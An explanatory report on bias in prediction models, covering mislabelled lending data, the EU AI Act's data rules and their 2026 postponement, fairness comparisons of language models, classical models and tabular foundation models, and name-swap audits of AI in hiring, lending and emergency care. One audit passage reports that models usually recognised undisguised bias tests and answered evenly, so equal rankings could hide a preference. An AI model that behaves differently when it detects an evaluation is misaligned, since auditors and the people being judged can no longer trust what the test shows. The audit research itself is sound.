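The last column gives the right threshold for group B in each case. If the records are correct but the lender assumes that repayers are missing, it will lend to people with up to a 36% chance of default. A loan at that risk loses, on average, almost half of what a repaid loan earns. If staff mislabelled one in eight repayers but the lender trusts its records, it will refuse anyone in group B whose true risk is above 14%. The lender could decide which case applies by assuming equal base rates, but it would be assuming what it needs to find out.

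Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, show how outside evidence can reveal faults that multiply a group's odds of an outcome, as the missing repayers multiply group B's odds of default by 1.7. An auditor compares the model's predictions with outcomes in an unbiased test set and searches for the group with the largest discrepancy. With enough data, this detects a fault of any size. If everyone in group B had a true risk of 20% and the test set contained 100 distinct combinations of features, their formulas imply that the auditor would need about 1,100 group B borrowers with trustworthy outcomes.

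Lenders can get such outcomes by rechecking payment histories and by accepting some applicants at random. The labels are worth checking early because false labels did damage in Ceccon and colleagues' tests.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data that developers use to train and test "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's credit or select job applicants. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Developers must have procedures that cover where the data came from, how they were labelled and what they are supposed to measure. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them and identify gaps in the data.

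As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the requirements for representative and accurate data. A system already in use on the start date is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

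The amendment also moved the rule on sensitive data from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, which already applies. To check for ethnic bias, a developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as a special category. Article 4a permits the use of such data if it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. These conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
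- The developer limits re-use, secures the data, controls access and does not let other parties see them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
- It records why it needed them.

The old rule covered only "providers" of high-risk systems. The amended Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias.

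This permission would let the lender compare error rates between ethnic groups. It is less suited to group thresholds, because these require each new applicant's ethnicity and the lender has to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The ban on access by other parties could also make an outside audit difficult.

The Act does not say how representative data must be. Ceccon and colleagues complain that regulation does not define methods for detecting and correcting bias. European standards are meant to fill in the detail, but *Standardised bias?* describes those on datasets and bias as still being drafted. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* describes a draft that defines measures of representativeness, completeness and correctness. *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, dates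 a separate draft on bias November 2026. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport outlines a 2025 version of the bias draft, with separate sections on reducing bias in raw data and in "data annotations", which include labels. The outline includes a note welcoming help with the section on measures of bias.

Article 10 can require a lender to count the people from each group in its files, compare them with its applicants and explain what its labels mean. An inspector could ask why medical cost is used to measure illness, or why staff gave one group longer to pay. These checks are useful, but perfectly representative files can still contain the 70 false defaults, and tests against those files will not reveal them. The requirement to avoid errors covers labels, but only "to the best extent possible", and the Article does not require anyone to recheck them against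 an independent source. It also cannot supply repayment records for people who never received a loan.

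## Language models and classical models on the same prediction tasks

All of these remedies start from the lender's own files. A language model can also use what it has learned from general text. Researchers have compared language models with classical models, such as logistic regression and random forests, which learn only from the lender's files.

### From a row to an answer

A language model works on text, so a program must first convert each record to words. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The program replaces codes with words and joins the column names and values into one string, such as "employment: self-employed; late payments: 1". It adds an instruction and, optionally, a few past cases with their labels. It then reads the model's answer or compares the probabilities the model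 assigns to the words for each outcome. The past cases affect the answer without changing the model's weights, which is why researchers call the method in-context learning.

A language model's prior training could help a small group. A classical model has to estimate the risk of group B's self-employed borrowers from only 50 files. A language model already has general information about self-employment and debt, so it has less to learn from those files. This lowers the variance of the estimate but may bias it, because the general pattern may not fit the lender's own borrowers.

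The text used to train a language model can link groups with outcomes in ways that a lender's own records don't support. The records might show that homeowners in groups A and B default equally often, but the model might still rate those in group B as riskier. Rechecking the lender's labels would not reveal the cause. Post-training can weaken such links or add new ones.

Cherepanova and colleagues cite studies in which language models beat XGBoost, a classical method that combines many decision trees, when labels were scarce. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, measured how long such an advantage lasts. An untrained language model has a fixed error e, while a classical model's error falls along the familiar curve αn^(−β) + δ as the number of labelled rows n grows. The two are equal at:

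n* = (α/(e − δ))^(1/β)

In Ding's study, 126 students compared two small language models, GPT-4.1 nano and mini, with classical models on 18 business datasets. In 86% of comparisons, the classical model outperformed the language model with the best of eight prompts at some sample size within the available training data. In 40%, it did so at the smallest size tested. When the classical model overtook the language model at a larger size, the median crossing point was about 6% of the training set. Adding five examples to the prompt reduced the language models' errors, but adding up to 20 helped little more.

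Ding did not compare groups, but a classical model probably needs more data in total to overtake a language model on a small group than on a large one. Suppose a lender's classical model needs 300 cases from a group before it predicts that group better than a language model does. With nine group A borrowers for every one in group B, it would need about 330 cases in total to do better for group A and 3,000 for group B. With 1,000 cases, the lender should use the classical model for group A and the language model for group B. This assumes that neither group's cases help to predict the other's, so the real gap between the two totals is probably smaller.

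### Eight corrections of each kind

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared language models with classical models after correcting both for bias. They used the Adult and COMPAS datasets, each divided by sex and by race, and the Credit dataset of 30,000 customers, divided by sex and by age.

The researchers trained four kinds of classical model on 80% of each dataset and applied eight corrections. Three changed the training data, one changed the training process, two adjusted the predictions afterwards, and two combined several models. They gave GPT-4o-mini 16 labelled examples with each case. The eight corrections for GPT-4o-mini changed these examples. Some balanced the groups and outcomes, one flipped labels, and others searched for sets of examples that gave accurate and fair predictions.

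The classical methods had smaller average gaps than the language model on all three measures: 48% smaller for selection rates, 60% for equal opportunity, and 52% for the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Their accuracy averaged about 76%, compared with 69% for the language model. The table shows equal opportunity gaps, where the positive outcome is the one that is good for the person: a high income, no new offence or no default. The "corrected" columns show averages across the eight methods.

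| Task | Classical, uncorrected | Classical, corrected | Language model, no examples | Language model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: sex | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Adult: race | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS: sex | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| COMPAS: race | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Credit: sex | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Credit: age | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

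One task, COMPAS by race, has a large influence on the averages. It accounts for nearly three-quarters of the difference between the two corrected columns, and without it the classical methods' advantage in equal opportunity would fall from 60% to 35%.

That task also gives the clearest sign of imported bias. With no past cases in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini was as accurate as the uncorrected classical models, at 64%, but its gap was three times as large. The model cannot have learned this gap from examples in the prompt. The gap may reflect stereotypes about race, or the weight the model gives to features such as previous offences. Name-swap audits, which change only a person's name or stated identity, can help distinguish these explanations.

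The classical models learned from thousands of rows, while the language model was given only 16. Li and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, by training them further on the full training sets. Fine-tuning on corrected data roughly halved the gaps compared with prompting. The fine-tuned models had smaller gaps than the classical methods in 11 of 18 comparisons, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On COMPAS by race, GPT-4o-mini still had a gap of 0.62 after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning with one of the data corrections.

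Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, typically on test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome. To measure the effect of this balancing, Li and colleagues tested the same methods on balanced and on random samples of 512 people from the Adult dataset. The average gap in selection rates was 138% larger in the random samples than in the balanced ones, and the average gap in equal opportunity was 50% larger.

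Much of the first increase is arithmetic, because balancing gives both groups the same base rate. A perfect predictor would therefore select equal shares of each group in the balanced samples, but not in the original data. The equal opportunity gap for sex was about 0.09 in both kinds of sample, while the gap for race rose from 0.09 in balanced samples to 0.17 in random ones. Chance may explain part of that rise, since a random sample of 512 people from Adult contains only about a dozen non-white people with high incomes. The balanced tests made language models look fairer, but it is uncertain by how much.

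### Stronger language models

GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model. Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and the classical methods still had smaller gaps on average. Without examples, GPT-5 had an equal opportunity gap between women and men of 0.32, compared with 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini, so greater general ability did not by itself make the predictions more equal.

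These averages understate what a careful user could achieve, because they include poor corrections such as flipping labels, which cut GPT-5's accuracy to 54% on the race task. With the best search procedure, GPT-5 reached 82.7% accuracy and a gap of 0.07 on the sex task. The classical corrections averaged 83.4% accuracy and a gap of 0.09, and one reached 84.5% and 0.03.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables in a single message, without tools. They replaced the columns of 31 datasets with varying numbers of random mixtures of the original columns. As columns were added, Claude's accuracy fell, while eight classical methods held steady or improved. With about 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common label. The test is harsh on a language model because its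 main advantage is general knowledge of what columns mean, and mixed columns have no real-world meaning.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also found that Claude had memorised some public datasets. They removed every row with a particular label from the examples, so that a method relying only on the prompt could not predict that label. Claude still recovered the missing labels almost perfectly in two datasets and to a large extent in two more. Adult, COMPAS and Credit are also public, so memorisation may have helped the language models in Li and colleagues' tests, though they still did worse than the classical models.

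Neither study measures group gaps for the leading models of late 2026. The newest models Li and colleagues tested are about a year old, and Garnelo and Czarnecki did not compare groups. A current model with tools could also write a program that trains a classical model on the lender's files. The predictions would again depend mainly on those files, including their faults.

### Models pretrained on invented tables

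Tabular foundation models are pretrained on tables instead of text. The best known is TabPFN, whose pretraining Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, describe. In outline, it repeats these steps over millions of tables:

1. A program invents a random system of causes and effects and generates a table from it.
2. It hides the labels of some rows.
3. The model predicts the hidden labels from the other rows, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors.

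The lender then supplies its files and the new applicants together, and TabPFN predicts the applicants' outcomes without further training. Its predictions approximate an average over many possible patterns, with more weight on those that fit the files. The estimate (K + 1)/(N + 2), which starts by treating every default rate as equally likely, is a simple case of this averaging. TabPFN has not learned stereotypes from text, but it also lacks general knowledge about what self-employment means.

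In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) compared tabular foundation models with classical models on 120 tasks from US census surveys, with people grouped by sex, age or race. The outcomes labelled positive included desirable ones, such as a high income or a job, and others, such as a long commute.

| Model | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
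| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 77.1% | 0.096 |
| TabPFN-2.5 (pretrained) | 77.0% | 0.098 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 0.100 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 0.097 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.094 |
| FairTFM, weak penalty | 72.9% | 0.065 |
| FairTFM, strong penalty | 68.8% | 0.025 |

The equal opportunity gaps of the two ordinary pretrained models are almost the same as those of the classical models, although the paper describes the pretrained models as the least fair. Pretraining raised accuracy by about 2.5 points over the best classical model. The classical models used default settings, so tuning them might narrow this difference.

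With FairTFM, the researchers try to build fairness into pretraining. For each invented table, the training program picks one column as the group attribute and removes it from the features. One part of the model predicts the label, and another predicts the group. Training improves the group predictor but reverses its correction signal before it reaches the layers both parts share, so those layers learn to discard information about the group. A lender can later mark sex or ethnicity as the group attribute without retraining the model.

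With a weak penalty, FairTFM was as accurate as logistic regression, and its gap was about 30% smaller. Results were mixed against classical models corrected for a specific task. In predicting income in Alabama, for example, the classical models gave a better trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates across age groups. FairTFM works by ignoring information, so it does not help a lender learn more about a small group. The average gaps do not show whether the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose or the other group's fell.

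### Small samples and missing people

If pretraining makes up for missing cases, its benefit should be clearest with small datasets. Liu and colleagues found that with 500 rows from the Adult dataset, TabPFN was more accurate than the classical models and had a smaller gap in selection rates between groups. With more rows, its gaps in error rates fluctuated and it had no consistent advantage.

In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) gave an earlier version of TabPFN between 100 and 5,000 rows. Accuracy rose with the number of rows, while the gaps between groups grew slightly and levelled off at about 700 rows. Giving the model equal numbers of rows from each group hardly reduced the gaps.

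One correction in that study made predictions less fair. It adjusted every feature to remove its correlation with the group, but TabPFN could predict people's group from the adjustments with up to 100% accuracy. On the income task, the gap in selection rates rose from 0.14 to 0.26. A more successful method used only past cases whose group was hard to predict from their features. On Adult, this reduced the equal opportunity gap from 0.09 to 0.04 but also lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%.

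Liu and colleagues also removed 70% of the people in certain subgroups from training samples of 500, such as women with long working hours in Adult and minority students with high admission-test scores in Law, a dataset about law students. The table shows the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, with the gap for an unaltered sample of the same size in brackets.

| Dataset | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
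|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 (0.29) | 0.33 (0.29) | 0.37 (0.25) | 0.32 (0.25) |
| Law | 0.33 (0.49) | 0.23 (0.33) | 0.27 (0.41) | 0.35 (0.46) |
| Bank | 0.18 (0.49) | 0.39 (0.50) | 0.33 (0.43) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Heart | 0.08 (0.04) | 0.12 (0.07) | 0.13 (0.18) | 0.13 (0.16) |

TabPFN had the smallest gap on Bank and on Heart, a small medical dataset, but not on Adult or Law. Removing people narrowed every model's gap on Law and Bank, so a small gap in this test is weak evidence that a model handled the missing cases well. In another test, the researchers added a column linked to the label in the training data and reversed the link in the test data. On Law, TabPFN's accuracy fell to 21%, compared with 56% for a random forest. On Heart, TabPFN's accuracy was 87%, compared with 68% for the random forest.

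### Whether pretraining helps the poorly covered group

An equal opportunity gap can shrink because a model gets worse for the better-served group. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, avoided this problem by measuring accuracy on the worst-served group. They defined groups by both an attribute and the label, so high-income women are one group and low-income women another. The table shows averages across five datasets.

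| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 74.4% | 49.3% |
| GEORGE (group DRO with estimated groups) | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| TabPFN-3, adapted with group DRO | 79.3% | 72.6% |

Pretraining alone raised the worst group's accuracy by two or three points. GEORGE, which does not use TabPFN, trains for the worst-served group and raised its accuracy by 17 points. Combining the two approaches worked best. The average counts every group equally regardless of size, so a model can raise it by predicting a rare label more often, even if it makes more mistakes overall.

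In a simulation in the same paper, predictions for people in small groups came mostly from other groups' cases, much as a pooled default rate for self-employed borrowers mostly describes group A. TabPFN gives each labelled row a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the predicted probability of default is the total weight on rows of borrowers who defaulted. Two large groups each made up 45% of the rows, and two small groups each made up 5%. For people in the large groups, a median of 97% of the weight was on their own group's rows, compared with 23% for people in the small groups. Adapting 0.016% of the model's parameters raised the small groups' figure to 56%.

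For a fixed table of data, pretraining mostly improves accuracy but does little to close the gap between well and poorly covered groups. When Kim and colleagues trained models on census income data from one state and tested them in another, even pretraining's small advantage for the worst group disappeared, with TabPFN-3 and XGBoost both at about 64%. Very small datasets may be an exception, because pretrained models have their largest accuracy advantage there. A lender could test this by keeping group A's files fixed, varying the number of files from group B between 20 and 1,000, and comparing pretrained and classical models on each group separately.

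## Audits of language models in hiring, lending and medicine

A name-swap audit tests whether a person's identity affects a language model's answers. The auditor gives the model the same case twice, changing only the name or the stated identity, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from that change.

The audit method comes from field experiments on employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés that had names typical of either White or Black Americans. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and again found a gap in favour of White names.

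### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used 14 language models in place of employers. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education and work history. Each model was told to act as a hiring manager and answered only "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer an applicant a telephone interview.

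Only the pairs with two different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, answered differently in 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the White name in 953 of them and only the Black name in 443:

gap = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The table includes six of the models.

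| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points for White names | 1.9 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.8 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point for Black names | 2.1 points for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 points for Black names | 0.2 points for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.4 points for Black names | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

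Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5's gap was larger than the 1.6-point gap among human employers in an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. That figure comes from comparing applications to the same employer for the same type of job. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a gap of 2.1 points from the same experiment, and by that figure GPT-3.5 matched human employers.

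Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurred because post-training first pushed models past neutrality and later brought them closer to it, but they did not test this. The trend relies on a single model from 2023, and the models also differ in size, developer and training text. Two Llama models released four months apart had gaps of 3.0 and 0.2 points, so something other than release date matters too. A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

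### How small a gap an audit can detect

An earlier study of charitable aid found that language models rated minority applicants higher when judging them one at a time but ranked some of them lower when comparing them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and emergency care. They put 40 names on 12 profiles in each field and asked Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3 for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people, making 40,726 requests in total.

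The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four group differences in each field and format. With a 5% threshold, 36 tests produce about two false alarms on average even if no real differences exist, so researchers apply a stricter standard when they run many tests. None of the 36 differences met that stricter standard. In hiring, the gap in yes decisions between Black and White applicants was −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +0.2).

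That interval rules out an average gap as large as GPT-3.5's, but it is consistent with the smaller gaps that Gao and colleagues found in later models. Only Qwen3.5-397B was in both audits. It favoured Black names by one point in the earlier audit, and a gap of that size in one of five models moves the average by only 0.2 points.

In one of two checks on how small a difference their audit could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial penalties of known size to the emergency-care rankings. Their method estimated a penalty of half a position as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish a penalty of a tenth of a position from zero.

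The researchers also used equivalence tests to check whether the data ruled out differences above a size chosen in advance, and they took those sizes from the charity study. In all three fields the ratings ruled out an effect that large, though only just in hiring, where Black applicants still received ratings 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale. For rankings in hiring, they had to add 12,000 more ranked places to rule out the charity study's largest penalty, 0.067 positions. In lending and emergency care, the ranking tests could detect only penalties above 0.13 and 0.23 positions, respectively, so a penalty of the published size remains possible there.

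The models usually recognised an undisguised test for bias. When four applications were identical except for names from four racial groups, the models ranked them all equal. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked four applications equal when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the equal rankings don't show whether the models were hiding a racial preference.

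Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised sets, in which the applicants also differed in quality. The models never ranked everyone equal in these sets, and only 2% of their open-ended answers mentioned a fairness test. The figure was 70% with a multiple-choice question, but it was 74% for control sets with no racial contrast, so the models had apparently taken the answer from the list of options.

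An applicant's place in the list affected the final ranking about as much as race or gender did. Applicants listed first gained about a tenth of a position. In standardised units, that is roughly twice the largest demographic difference, though the gap between the two could be due to chance.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a much stronger effect in the opposite direction. They gave four open-weight models pairs of résumés in which one was clearly better qualified. All four chose the better résumé more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the better résumé less than half the time when it came first. If an employer sorts applicants by surname, such an effect could favour some ethnic groups over others, because surnames differ between groups. Running each comparison in both orders would reveal the effect.

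Roy and colleagues also swapped Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes and tribes for other surnames, and found no significant overall effect on scores. Some individual résumés did score very differently when the surname changed, including one that scored 55 under one surname and 78 under another. But the researchers picked out these examples afterwards, and other cases go in the opposite direction, so the examples show instability more clearly than bias.

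### Cues other than names

Real résumés reveal identity through more than a name. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six ethnic groups. They added names, pronouns, memberships and descriptions typical of how people write about each gender. For example, a woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every version in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert trained in fairness. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

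The descriptions changed along with the names, so the researchers used 300 of the résumés to measure the two effects separately. They gave some versions a man's name, title and pronouns but kept the wording written for women, and gave others a woman's name, title and pronouns with the wording written for men. The table shows how much each change raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate.

| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Wording written for men | Both |
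|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama | 1.3% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Mistral | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

In the role of the senior expert, only Llama still responded significantly to the name, title and pronouns, but all four models responded to the wording. The wording effect is harder to interpret because "technical lead" could be relevant information about a job, and because a language model wrote the descriptions, which nobody checked against how men and women describe themselves. But if women do describe the same work in less technical terms, a model could estimate lower salaries for them without reacting to their names.

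The results also depend on the question asked. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to interview, while the DeepSeek model in this study estimated higher salaries for men. These may be different versions of the model, but findings about interview decisions cannot be assumed to apply to pay. The comparisons between ethnic groups are less reliable than those between men and women, because models asked to identify the applicant's group recognised the White versions only 8% of the time.

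The wording of a job advertisement can also affect candidates' scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on invented advertisements and stated each candidate's race or gender outright. Advertisements that stressed competition and decisiveness lowered the scores of female candidates. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates, with an effect of 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum). The job title stayed the same in the race test but changed in the main gender test, for example from "Patient Care Coordinator" to "Regional Director", so wording was not the only difference between the advertisements in that gender test.

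A prompt with realistic detail may produce gaps between groups that a short prompt does not. Keita and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic hiring context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result may not extend to a company's full hiring instructions.

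Dialect is another cue that names do not capture. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people whose text was in African American English. The models responded more favourably when the prompt stated a person's race than when only the dialect implied it. This is the main reason to doubt that a model has no racial bias when tests using names find none. None of the 2026 audits described above varied dialect, so they do not show whether newer models still respond to it this way.

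### Urgency ratings in emergency care

Medical audits use the same method with patients. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department. The patients in each pair had the same complaint, vital signs and medication, but one was a man and the other a woman, each with a first name to match. Five models rated each patient's urgency on the standard scale from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). The ratings differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs.

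An auditor needs to know the noise floor, or how often the model changes its answer to an identical case, before treating such a figure as bias. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently even at settings meant to remove randomness. When Young and Matthews repeated 499 cases with Gemini-3-Flash, the rating changed in two (0.4%). They did not run this test on the other four models.

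Another part of their study gives a rough substitute, because there they removed the name, age and gender from every case as a possible remedy for bias. The two versions of a case should then be identical, so any remaining differences are probably noise.

| Model | Pairs rated differently | Women rated less urgent, for each man rated less urgent | Pairs rated differently without name, age and gender |
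|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models reacted to gender more than chance would explain. The last column supports this for Gemini-3-Flash and, less strongly, for GPT-4.1-Nano. For the other three, noise could account for nearly all the changed ratings. The comparison is only approximate, because removing a patient's age also makes the case harder to judge and may make the answers less stable.

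The direction of the changes is better evidence, since noise should affect men and women equally. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent rating to the woman in about 765 pairs and to the man in about 356, a net difference of 4.4% of all pairs. In cases of chest pain, the split was 91 to 10. Gemini-3-Flash tilted the same way, but less. Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they should be, and both models undertriaged women relative to men. Nemotron-3-Super tilted slightly against men, and the other two models showed no clear direction. DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings were nearly as well calibrated for women as for men, so checking calibration alone would have missed the problem.

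Further tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 traced much of the imbalance to the stated gender. Changing only the words for gender gave a ratio of 1.57, while swapping a name for another of the same gender and race gave 1.02. Telling the model to ignore demographics hardly helped, with a ratio of 2.12. For Mistral-Small-3.2 and GPT-4.1-Nano, the same instruction roughly tripled or quadrupled the share of pairs with different ratings. Nobody measured how often ratings differed by chance under that instruction, so those models may have become more biased or just less stable.

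An older audit by Omar and colleagues (2025) covered more models and more kinds of patient. It gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 demographic versions, which produced 1.7 million answers. Young and Matthews describe its finding as pervasive bias across the models. Other labels may matter more than race and gender, however. Another triage audit compared models' decisions with patients' outcomes. It found that mentions of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

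### Pain ratings and opioids

In November 2026, Young and Matthews published another audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, with a very different result. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. The patients were men and women from four racial groups, and the prompt either stated the patient's identity or implied it with a name. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

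The researchers made 1,386 comparisons with a White man who had the same condition. None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. A weaker correction, applied within each model, left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning on, offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

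The evidence against large differences in pain ratings is strong. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the data ruled out differences of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The evidence on opioids is weaker because a yes-or-no answer gives less information than a rating. In the least certain comparison on those 50 cases, the rate at which a model offered an opioid could still have differed by up to about 16 percentage points. A first study with only six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Much smaller differences would matter in a real hospital.

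The two medical audits contradict each other less than they seem to, partly because the first counted every changed rating, while the second averaged the differences, so changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The first also had 9,346 pairs for each model. The second had 150 pairs for each identity and type of cue on the clinician's cases, so a net shift of four points, like DeepSeek-V3.1's, could easily go unnoticed in the opioid decisions. The audits also used different tasks and mostly different models.

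Random variation explains most of the changed answers in the pain audit. When the researchers changed both the patient's identity and the random seed, which controls this variation, the answer changed only about half a percentage point more often than when they changed the seed alone. Random variation can be high in this area of medicine. In a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, cited by Young and Matthews, one clinical system changed its decision about caution with controlled drugs in 17.9% of repeated requests.

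The pain audit also shows that a single name can mislead. Gemma 3 appeared to rate nearly all other patients' pain slightly higher than a White man's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White male names the researchers used, Greg Baker, and it nearly disappeared with the other, Todd Walsh. An audit that used only Greg Baker could have reported a bias against White men. Tonneau and colleagues similarly found, using 14.8 million prompts, that different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias.

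The choice of model affected treatment far more than the patient's identity did. The models gave the same White man the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration. Running Gemma 3 through a different service and at a different numerical precision raised its rate of high doses by about 25 percentage points. A hospital therefore cannot rely on an audit of the same model in a different setup.

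### Equal treatment and equal accuracy

A system can pass a name-swap audit perfectly and still serve one group badly. The lender's formula uses only second jobs, so swapping names cannot change its scores, yet it rates group B's safer borrowers as riskier. A name swap also would not have exposed the bias in the medical software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, because the software did not use race.

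Name swaps give both people in a pair the same record, so they miss errors a model may make when records differ between groups, for instance in how people describe their work or how often they see a doctor. Detecting these errors requires real cases with trustworthy outcomes, such as whether someone repaid a loan or did a job well. The hiring and lending audits used no such outcomes. *EQUITRIAGE* compared urgency ratings with hospital admissions, but doctors' decisions to admit patients can also be biased.

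None of these audits covers the strongest models of December 2026. The newest models tested from the leading American companies were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Vohra and Ravikiran's study. The pain audit included Beam, an open-weight model released in October 2026, but the models it tested from those companies were older or smaller.

### The lawsuit against Workday

A major discrimination case in the United States concerns the screening software of Workday, which sells hiring tools to large employers. Derek Mobley, who first sued the company in 2023, claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening,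 faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

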